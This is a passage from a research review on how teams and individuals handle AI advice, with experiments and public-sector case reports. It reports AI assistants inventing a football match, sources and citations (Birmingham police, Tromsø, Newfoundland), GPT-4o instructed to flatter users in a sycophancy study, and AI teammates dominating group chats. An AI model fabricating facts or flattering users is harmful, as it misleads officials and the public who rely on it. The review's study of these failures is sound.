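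In another part of the game, agents could answer by themselves, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. After the opening words of a question, which described a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active. But they made 73% of their muting decisions later than was ideal, so the agent might already have lost them points.

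### Are groups harder to mislead than individuals?

The trivia teams look far more resistant to wrong advice than the people who worked alone with Shaw and Nave's chatbot, partly because the two figures cover different groups. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they opened the chat, but that figure includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway, while the trivia figure covers only teams that had the right answer first.

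The teams also had several advantages besides discussion: they were experts, they had committed themselves to an answer, they saw two agents that could contradict each other, and they soon learned whether they had been right. Payment and immediate feedback alone made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more of the wrong advice. Gor and colleagues did not have individual players answer the same questions under the same rules, so we cannot tell how much of the teams' resistance came from discussion.

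The puzzle teams lacked most of these advantages. No member had expertise relevant to a puzzle about cursed chests, the assistant spoke while people were still forming their ideas, and there was no second assistant to contradict it. The difference between the experiments suggests that discussion protects a group mainly when a member has independent grounds for objecting. The couriers have such grounds when the subject is waiting in restaurants, but not when it is pay in another city.

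### When talking to a model improves an answer

Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* that discussion helps when one partner is unsure about the questions that the other is more likely to get right. Disagreement alone is not enough, because the partners also need some way to tell whose answer to keep.

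The possible gain can be written as

Σ w(c) × max(0, b(c) − a(c))

where c is a level of confidence of the more accurate partner, w(c) is the share of questions at that level, a(c) is that partner's accuracy on those questions, and b(c) is the other partner's accuracy on them. The sum is the improvement the pair would get if the better partner gave way at exactly those levels of confidence where the other was more often right.

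Suppose a courier answers 100 questions. She is sure about 60 and gets 90% of them right, and she is unsure about 40 and gets half of them right, for a total of 74. A model that is right 70% of the time on both kinds is less accurate than she is overall, but if she takes its answer whenever she is unsure, she gets 54 + 28 = 82 right. If her confidence were unrelated to her accuracy, so that she was right 74% of the time whether sure or not, she would gain nothing by doing this.

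Sheffer and colleagues recruited 32 medical students to answer 50 questions on children's medicine, discuss some of them with GPT-4 Turbo and then answer again. In the 30 student-model pairs with complete data, both became more accurate. Groups of three students also improved by discussing a different set of questions. But when two LLMs discussed medical questions, the better one's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.7%, while the worse one's rose from 71.9% to 78.0%. The better model's confidence was not a useful guide to when it should defer to the other model.

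The students chose which questions to discuss and picked only 36% of them, probably ones they found difficult, where a second opinion is most useful. In a meeting, a model may comment on everything, including points that people already have right. The model may also have confidently talked some students out of correct answers, since an average gain requires only that it corrected students more often than it misled them. The experiments also differed in their questions, languages and number of options, so they cannot show that having a human in the conversation caused the difference in results.

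The account suggests a reason to record confidence before consulting a model. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, access to mostly wrong AI answers made people more confident. A courier who rates her confidence after reading the model's answer may therefore no longer know which questions she was unsure about.

### An AI that knows only part of the story

A model can also give a group bad advice because it lacks some of the facts. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving 215 people in 81 teams a hidden profile task, in which the facts are scattered among the members. Some teams had no AI, some had a ChatGPT-based member whose "centralized" knowledge combined the scattered facts, and the rest had an AI member that, like a human member, knew only some of them.

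Teams with an AI made more accurate decisions than teams without one when the AI had centralized knowledge, but not when its knowledge was uneven. The AI with uneven knowledge still somewhat reduced the usual problems with sharing information, but teams mistrusted it more, approached it more critically, and made poorer use of the information it provided.

In the courier version, a model that has all three points for a higher fee and all five for paid waiting time can list them. A model that has only the three points every courier knows and one other will probably recommend the higher fee, which each courier also favours at first. Its statements may all be true, and its recommendation follows from the information it has, but it adds a sixth recommendation for the worse option.

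The couriers would have trouble telling these two models apart because both would answer fluently. Mistrust is sensible if the model has little information, but it can also lead people to ignore the one useful fact that only the model has. Zercher and colleagues draw on a theory of group decisions in which people give more weight to information that others confirm. If only the AI has a fact, no group member can confirm it.

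In practice, a model will probably have only some of the relevant information, because it depends on what people give it. If one courier uploads the complaints but nobody mentions a colleague's conversation with the company, the model's advice won't take that conversation into account. A group can reduce this problem by checking what information the model has before asking for a recommendation. But the experiment was exploratory, so its explanation of why the teams with the less informed AI failed to improve needs a separate test.

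### The most talkative member of the team

An AI may harm a discussion even if its contributions are true and relevant. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues. In it, 33 groups discussed by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded in a storm. Midway through the 18-minute discussion, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each, and the other 16 had two students and "Clever Lamarr", an AI persona that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and now old model.

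The AI contributed the most to the conversation in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' and conveyed less meaning per turn. The students still responded to it about as much as they did to people.

Students in groups with an AI teammate responded less to each other. A measure of how much students picked up on their teammates' contributions averaged 0.065 in these groups and 0.098 in groups without the AI, a difference of about a third. This gap was present from the start and did not change measurably during the discussion. Students with an AI teammate also felt that members had less equal influence and reported less sense of belonging, though the result for belonging was at the edge of statistical significance.

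This could matter for a group that needs to share scattered facts. If one courier mentions waiting and the model immediately and fluently restates the case for higher fees, the others may answer the model and leave the remark about waiting unanswered. The rescue discussion had no best answer that depended on sharing facts, so the experiment could not measure how often this happens.

Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the experiment had no strong measure of decision quality. Groups with the AI also had two students instead of three, which changes how people talk to one another even without an AI. SmarterArticles replies that each student wrote less in these groups, whereas one might expect each to write more when there are two instead of three. But the AI wrote so much of the discussion that it may have made up for the missing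 student.

The AI's settings may also explain part of the result. According to Graffius, its messages were limited to 50 tokens, or about 40 words, so it must have dominated by posting often. Short, frequent messages are likely to contain little new information. Among the 16 groups, students felt less valued the more the AI talked, with a correlation of −0.52. With so few groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to almost zero. Nobody varied how much the AI talked, so the correlation does not show whether a quieter AI would have made students feel more valued.

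*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) found that a GPT-4 teammate often drove a group's decisions while remaining socially detached. In *Coordinating Minds*, students randomly assigned to teams without an AI reported learning more from one another and considering everyone's ideas more fully than students in teams with one.

But an AI does not always make a discussion less balanced. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) cites an earlier study in which small groups of sports fans predicted the results of baseball games. A few people were less likely to dominate the discussion when the group included AI contributors that reacted to the conversation. The AI's role may matter more than its presence, since these contributors were there to keep the group informed, whereas Clever Lamarr was a peer with opinions.

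*Out of sync* (2026) followed groups that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. Participants gave the AI low ratings for helpfulness, but their views of the team's collaboration improved. The AI did not prevent this improvement, but it may not have caused it either, since people usually work together better as they get to know one another.

### Encouraging and contrary teammates

An AI's manner can affect a group separately from the accuracy of its contributions. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute chat about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Some groups included one or two AI members with names such as Kevin or Bob. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and participants were not good at detecting one. Some AI members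 were encouraging and sought consensus, while others questioned and challenged what people wrote.

Contrarian AI members lowered *psychological safety*, people's sense that they can speak up without others holding it against them. Outside raters also judged the discussion to be worse. Encouraging AI members improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects did not depend on whether people had recognized the AI.

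An encouraging model is not necessarily better for the couriers. If they have agreed on the wrong demand, a teammate that praises the idea and builds consensus will make the meeting more pleasant and the mistake harder to correct. Groups assign a devil's advocate because they may need someone to object. But if the objections make a hesitant member less willing to speak, the group could lose a fact that only she knows. Participants in this experiment also thought they were arguing with a person. They might have taken the same objections less personally from a model that everyone knew was there to object.

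## Field evidence and case reports

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can watch how a group uses it. When a public body uses bad information, investigators have to work out its effect afterwards from emails, minutes and interviews. They have done this in unusual detail for a decision about a football match in Birmingham, England.

### How a fictitious match got into a police document

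Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group brings together the police, councillors and others to advise the city council on safety at sports grounds. On 16 October 2025, it decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa three weeks later. Bans on away supporters are rare, and the prime minister publicly called this one wrong.

The following week, West Midlands Police gave the group a document setting out the force's evidence. According to the document, Maccabi had last played in the UK in November 2023, against West Ham United. That match never took place, and the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

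Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced the error in a letter to MPs. On 5 September, an intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The answer reached the silver commander, who plans the operation, by email the same day and went into the plan. On 17 September, the intelligence manager repeated it at the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the strategy. Five weeks later it was in the document for the advisory group, where it looked like any other piece of police intelligence.

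Anyone involved could have caught the mistake by looking up Maccabi's past matches. The force's football officer did search Google for the same information, but Guildford did not explain what that search found or whether anybody compared the two results. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported for the police inspectorate that some of the document's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the document.

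The advisory group was the last check, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticizes it for not challenging the police enough. The group's chair did ask for a clearer rationale on 9 October, but the committee thinks the police used such requests to strengthen their case, and some of what they added was false. Cooke noted that an unusual number of senior officers came to the meetings, and he thought they argued so emphatically that members had little choice but to agree. The members were in a similar position to the puzzle team that felt obliged to trust its "Puzzle Master".

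### From denial to admission

The policing minister asked the force on 24 November where its intelligence had come from (Jones, 2025). A week later, Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told the committee that the force did not use AI. Steerpike, a column in *The Spectator*, quotes him as blaming "one individual doing one Google search".

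Another member of the force had told inspectors that the match came from Copilot. Guildford says he learned this on 9 January. He then corrected his evidence and apologized.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticized him for not finding out in the five weeks since its first question about AI. The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized, which may have made staff reluctant to mention it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Guildford announced his retirement in January after the home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him.

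In August, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford and four others. One of them is a staff member who allegedly obtained false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation could end without disciplinary proceedings.

### Did the error change the decision?

In Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026), the MP Caroline Dinenage says that the decision was "partly made" on the basis of the fictitious match, but the dates make this unlikely.

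Senior officers heard about the match on 17 September, when they still planned to admit Maccabi's supporters. They changed their minds after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October and reading official Dutch reports, both about the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

The advisory group made its decision after oral briefings on 7 and 16 October. Cooke reviewed recordings of both and found that the first was materially accurate apart from a remark about burning flags, and that the second had none of the errors in the later document. That document, which mentions the West Ham match, is dated 23 October, a week after the decision.

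The IOPC nevertheless writes that the document "underpinned" the ban. It may have influenced a later decision, because the group met again on 24 October to consider the question afresh, and the ban stayed in place. Even so, the match was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed:

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
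| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch police said they deployed 1,200 |
| More than 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
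| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Of the eight claims, the one about West Ham is the weakest argument for a ban, because it gives only an opponent, a competition and a date. The other seven make the violence in Amsterdam, or the supporters' part in it, sound worse than the evidence showed.

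Copilot may have done more harm through the claims about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key ones also came from a Copilot query. A letter that the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision, contained some AI-derived material. The police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke points out that these inaccuracies "would of course have been in" the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend. According to the committee, the force's assessment of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for the ban.

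However, the police already favoured a ban by 9 October, when the chair asked them to justify it. The committee does not give the date of the Amsterdam query or identify the claims that came from it. Copilot may have helped the police reach their view, or it may only have supplied arguments for it afterwards.

Cooke and the committee both concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, defines this as treating new information as confirmation of existing beliefs. Gor and colleagues' trivia teams had a similar weakness when an AI agreed with their mistakes. Officers who already thought the supporters were violent had little reason to question a claim that they had thrown people into a river.

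The police also had other reasons for a ban. They had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves before the match, and they wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder involving Legia Warsaw's supporters in 2023. Councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group, and the committee could not rule out political influence.

Some of the force's mistakes had no known connection to AI. For example, officers told the group that they had consulted local Jewish groups when they had not. One officer threw away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police, so nobody can establish exactly what they told him.

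The fictitious match very probably did not cause the ban. Copilot's claims about Amsterdam may have contributed to it, but neither Cooke nor the committee showed that the group would have decided differently without those claims.

### Tromsø's school closures

In February 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing eight schools and asked the public for comments. Its background report cited research on education, but a newspaper could trace only seven of the 18 listed sources, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. One of the others, a book on quality in schools attributed to Thomas Nordahl, does not exist. The municipality's chief administrator admitted that staff had used AI.

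Staff who train teachers at the local university found the false sources while writing their response to the proposal. The municipality had missed them because people were responsible for checking their own work and the managers' review was too general to catch such errors, according to PwC's evaluation for the municipality, *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025). Three of those managers received the documents only four days before publication.

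There may have been an earlier chance to check the sources. In *Skolen min*, Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) list an article from their newspaper, iTromsø, whose headline refers to a warning about the sources two months before publication.

The municipality halted the consultation and withdrew the proposal before the elected council voted on it. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the director responsible for schools stepped down. The discovery of the false sources clearly affected the proposal's fate, but it is harder to tell whether AI affected its content.

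PwC concluded that it had not, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That decision explains the proposal to close schools, but not the choice of those eight. After a long dispute, iTromsø obtained several hundred pages of the municipality's ChatGPT logs. Giske and colleagues report that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. According to another iTromsø headline, someone asked ChatGPT which schools could close.

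This weakens but does not refute PwC's conclusion. Asking ChatGPT for a list does not show that anybody used the answer, and the municipality had sent PwC the logs.

The case also seems to include overly broad output. Before the false sources came to light, parents and school staff complained at public meetings that the analysis was thin. Giske and colleagues think that perhaps the worst problem was that officials' use of AI had replaced analysis of local conditions with empty policy language. They built their own AI detector to look for such text, and they report that the logs later confirmed much of what it flagged. They do not say how many mistakes it made, and their account is not neutral because it is an entry for a journalism award.

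The newspaper had used an LLM for its own research on the closures. The tool cited the original documents so that reporters could check each answer.

### Newfoundland's education plan

On 28 August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord. The government's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) describes it as a ten-year vision with 110 "calls to transformation", informed by extensive consultation. The accord ran to 418 pages and took 18 months to complete, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025). One of the calls was for students and teachers to learn about AI, including its ethics.

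Educators noticed the problem after publication. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes a report by the broadcaster CBC of at least 15 citations to nonexistent works, including a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. Memorial University's *MUN academics say fabricated citations may have been produced using AI* (2025) names three academics who suspected that AI had generated the citations.

VOCM, a local news outlet, reported that the education minister and the plan's authors acknowledged the errors and promised corrections, but that the minister insisted nobody had used AI to create the report. After a change of government, the education ministry described the false citations as AI-generated and promised an updated version, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The evidence that AI was responsible is good, but how the errors got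 in is much less clear than in Birmingham.

Newfoundland kept its finished Education Accord and set out to correct it, whereas Tromsø withdrew a draft. The head of the teachers' association remained optimistic about the accord but said the errors were making teachers look at its recommendations differently. The new government was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*.

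A recommendation may be sound even if its source does not exist, so the 15 citations do not show that any of the 110 calls was wrong. But readers have to find other evidence for the claims those citations were meant to support.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports can show how an error entered a document, but not how common such errors are. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many documents public bodies prepare with AI, and no such count exists. We can't use current models' error rates on test questions instead, because they don't measure how many mistakes staff correct before anyone else sees them.

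Case reports also leave out errors that nobody notices, so they can't be used on their own to work out how many errors occur. For example, 30 known cases would mean 300 bad documents if readers catch one in ten, or 3,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

The known cases are probably not typical. Many people cared about the ban and the school closures, so reporters, opponents and specialists had a reason to read the documents closely. iTromsø had made school closures an investigative priority months before the proposal appeared. A routine report on drainage is unlikely to get as much attention.

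The errors in these cases were also comparatively easy to prove, because people can check whether a match, book or film exists. A distorted summary like the couriers' is harder to expose, so public scandals are better evidence about invented facts than about distortions.

A council could better estimate how many of its reports contain invented sources by checking every source in 200 reports chosen at random. If six reports contained an invented source, the rate would be about 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. This would include errors nobody had noticed, but it would not show what the council would have decided without them.

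Answering that question requires a comparison, but no second advisory group in Birmingham considered the same match without Copilot. Case reports are also not a fair sample of AI's good and bad effects, because an inquiry is unlikely when AI helps an official correct a mistake.

### A field experiment in child protection

One field experiment did have a comparison group, although its tool was not an LLM. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) studied teams of social workers in a US county who respond to reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Each team of about five people looks up the family's history, discusses the report and decides whether to send an investigator, which it does about 30% of the time. The experiment covered 4,681 cases, and in a randomly chosen share of them the team could also consult an algorithm.

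The algorithm uses past child welfare records to estimate the probability that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20. It is a LASSO logistic regression, a statistical method that selects and combines the most useful information in the records. It does not write summaries or propose solutions, so it cannot invent a source.

Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. Children in those cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the comparison group. This is strong evidence of a benefit because the hospital records did not depend on the social workers' assessment of their own work.

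The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to discuss information it did not cover, such as the family's structure and recent changes in its circumstances. The gains came mainly from complicated cases, including some in which workers had expressed uncertainty. They did not come from investigating more families overall or from sending more investigators to children with high scores. Unlike the unhelpful assistant in the puzzle experiment, this tool seems to have drawn the teams' attention to facts that mattered.

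The social workers had two advantages over Birmingham's advisory group. They understood what information went into the score, and they had information that the algorithm lacked. The advisory group apparently did not know that AI had supplied any of the claims in front of it.

The 21% figure combines cases where the score was a good guide with cases where it was misleading, so it shows that the tool helped on balance but not how well teams dealt with its mistakes. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the main result because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide any cases alone.

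Grimon and Mills suggest that group discussion may have contributed to the success. They found that the algorithm reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it. But every case went to a team, so the experiment cannot show whether a social worker deciding alone would have benefited less.

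## Trials of interfaces meant to expose errors

An interface can change how much advice people accept without making them better at judging it. Suppose a courier accepts 80% of a model's right suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones, and a warning banner lowers these figures to 60% and 40%. She now accepts fewer wrong suggestions but also rejects more right ones. The gap between the two figures is still 20 points, so she is no better at telling good advice from bad. An interface that exposes errors should widen that gap. Most trials tested people working alone, so they don't show how these interfaces affect group decisions.

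### Showing what each input suggested

Some AI systems combine several kinds of input, such as photographs and text, into one recommendation. Also showing people the recommendation based on each input might help them spot a weak combined one, because they could see when the separate recommendations conflicted. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, its specifications, and both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group got written explanations.

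People who saw only the combined verdict followed it in 67.8% of the cases where it was right and 56.2% of the cases where it was wrong. With the separate verdicts and explanations, they followed 77.4% of the right verdicts and 64.6% of the wrong ones. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8.

Accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would lower their accuracy. Even with the fuller display, people were less accurate than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

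Showing the separate verdicts influenced people only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, it raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the photographs and specifications supported different verdicts, showing the conflict made almost no difference.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason for extra confidence, and people lost nothing by ignoring conflict. In real systems, conflict may well be a sign of error. People might learn to use it if they found out afterwards who had been right, but the participants in this study were never told.

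This resembles the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe. If a model splits the couriers' complaints about waiting between two headings and then does the same with app-store reviews, the couriers may count one error as two pieces of evidence.

### Written reasons and highlighted passages

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether tutors' remarks to students were effective praise. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, sometimes with written reasoning and sometimes with highlighting on the passages it labeled as good praise. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%, and each person judged 20 remarks with each version of the interface. The table combines the paper's figures for the two groups, with gaps calculated before rounding.

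| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 53% | 24 points |
| Verdict only | 83% | 71% | 12 points |
| Verdict and highlighting | 85% | 72% | 13 points |
| Verdict and reasoning | 86% | 77% | 9 points |
| All three | 88% | 78% | 10 points |

The AI made its mistakes on hard cases, where people without its help made the same mistake about half the time. Seeing the AI's verdict made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Written reasoning strengthened both effects, which fits Lane and colleagues' finding that persuasive rationales led evaluators to reject good proposals. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error.

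Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, but reading them increased the average time people spent on each remark from six or seven seconds with the verdict alone to between 10 and 13 seconds. The AI was always right on the first five remarks, because the researchers didn't want early errors to destroy people's confidence in it. That may have made people trust it more.

The tutors' expertise made them more sceptical of the AI but not much better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Averaged over the four versions with AI, tutors followed 70% of the wrong verdicts and the online recruits followed 80%. But tutors also followed fewer of the right ones, 82% compared with 89%, so they were slightly less accurate overall.

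### Marking the doubtful numbers

In the tutoring study, highlighting showed what the AI based its verdict on. Highlighting can also show where the AI is uncertain, which has produced one of the better results.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first tested how people search without an interface meant to expose errors. They asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by comparing pairs of SUVs, where the better one had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that gave direct answers without links to sources. The last comparison involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

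On the four easier comparisons, people using the LLM tool were right about 95% of the time and people using the search engine about 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM users took an average of 1.6 minutes, compared with 3.4 for the search engine users. But on the last comparison, only 47% of the LLM users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

Of the 51 people who used the LLM, the 27 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and the 24 who got accurate information chose the right one. None of the 27 went back to check a measurement. Among people who asked only one question, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's wording, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate answers. Despite the errors, LLM users rated their results as reliable as search-engine users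 rated theirs.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability of each number it generated. One version of the tool marked numbers in red if their probability was 50% or less. Another also marked the rest in green, and a third had no colours. On the comparison where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easier comparisons was high in all three groups.

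The colour highlighting made people check more often when there was an error to find. With highlighting, 5 of the 24 people who asked for a direct comparison on an easier task followed it up, compared with 15 of 31 on the task where the tool tended to be wrong. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 people followed up on either task, although all 19 were right on the first and wrong on the second. Unlike the separate verdicts on used cars, this design helped people tell right advice from wrong.

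The experiment's conditions favoured highlighting, though. Spatharioti and colleagues had arranged for the errors to come with low confidence and for the tool to have the correct measurements for every later question, so a red mark was a good warning and people could get the right numbers by asking again. The experiment doesn't show what people would do with a false number marked in green, and an AI can be confidently wrong, as in Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments.

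A warning can also fail because people notice it but carry on anyway. About half of those shown the doubtful comparison marked in red did not follow it up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of 77 people who worked with an LLM containing planted misinformation. The most reliant participants often copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

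Highlighting did much less in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose chickpeas or jellybeans they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people reject more of the wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more of the right advice, and it did not significantly improve their judgment overall.

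The tasks probably explain much of the difference. When a car's cargo space is marked in red, the user can look up the figure, which decides the comparison. A red word in a logical argument shows only that the model might have chosen another word. The argument can be wrong even if every word in it was probable, and the reader can't look up whether it is right. For the couriers, highlighting might help with the claim about pay in the next city, but it is less likely to reveal that a summary has split one complaint between two headings.

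### Disclaimers

Unlike the GigSense study, Bo and colleagues' experiment tested the effect of a disclaimer, which reminded people to verify the advice because the model might lack information about their situation. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer accepted wrong advice less often and also rejected right advice less often. No other design in the experiment reduced both errors.

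This evidence is encouraging but weak. It rests on two questions, and the disclaimer did not help people judge advice about the jars or significantly raise the share of logic questions they answered correctly. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a message that never changes.

Their main measure can also be misleading. It divides the share of right advice that people accept by the share of wrong advice they accept. In the warning banner example, this ratio would rise from 1.33 to 1.5 even though the courier had become no better at telling right advice from wrong. The disclaimer's result on the logic questions does not have this problem, because both kinds of error fell.

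Other disclaimers have had little effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in deliberately ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one. They rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so there was little room for a warning to reduce how often they did. Because either diagnosis was defensible, the trial also can't show whether the warning would have helped students tell right advice from wrong.

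A stronger warning changed people's opinion of a chatbot but did not clearly reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner stating that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

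The results don't rule out a small benefit, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt. But the warning had no clear effect on people's conclusions, even though it described exactly what the chatbot was doing, which ordinary disclaimers don't. Five couriers who are already sure that low fees are the problem might read the same warning, agree that chatbots flatter people, and still believe they deserved the model's praise.

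Merely telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do even less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot arguing for a policy raised people's support by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, even though 97.8% remembered the label afterwards. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence, but resisting persuasion is useful only when the argument is bad.

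### Advice from several AIs

A second AI might expose an error that a warning doesn't, by giving a different answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with panels of one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for their predictions. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. Participants made a first prediction alone, saw the advice, and then decided.

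Three advisers were somewhat better than one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task.

The effect of a panel depended on whether its advisers agreed with each other. The table covers cases with three advisers where a person's first answer differed from the majority's.

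| Task and panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, all agree | 90% | 79% |
| Income, one dissents | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, all agree | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, one dissents | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, all agree | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, one dissents | 37% | 35% |

When all three advisers agreed, people often gave up right answers for wrong ones. A single dissenter made this much less common but also made people less likely to accept a correction. The gap between the two columns is small throughout, so dissent mainly made people follow the panel less and did little to help them tell which side was right.

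Unanimity was still informative here, unlike the agreement in the used-car experiment. The advisers differed from one another, and when they all agreed, they were more accurate than the participants, so following them was often sensible. Five chatbots from different companies would fall between these two cases because they share many of their errors but not all.

When one of five AI advisers disagreed with the rest, people's accuracy still improved on all three tasks. With a three-to-two split, accuracy did not improve on any task, and people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. Some participants said disagreement among the AIs was confusing. Reading five explanations also took effort, and they gave little overall guidance when the panel was almost evenly split.

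Tsuchiya and Baba suggest organizing the advisers' reasons so that people can compare them, or having the AIs debate first and presenting the arguments on each side, but they tested neither idea. In a further experiment with 88 people, they gave three advisers names, photographs and a conversational tone. This changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed the advice.

### Withholding or delaying the answer

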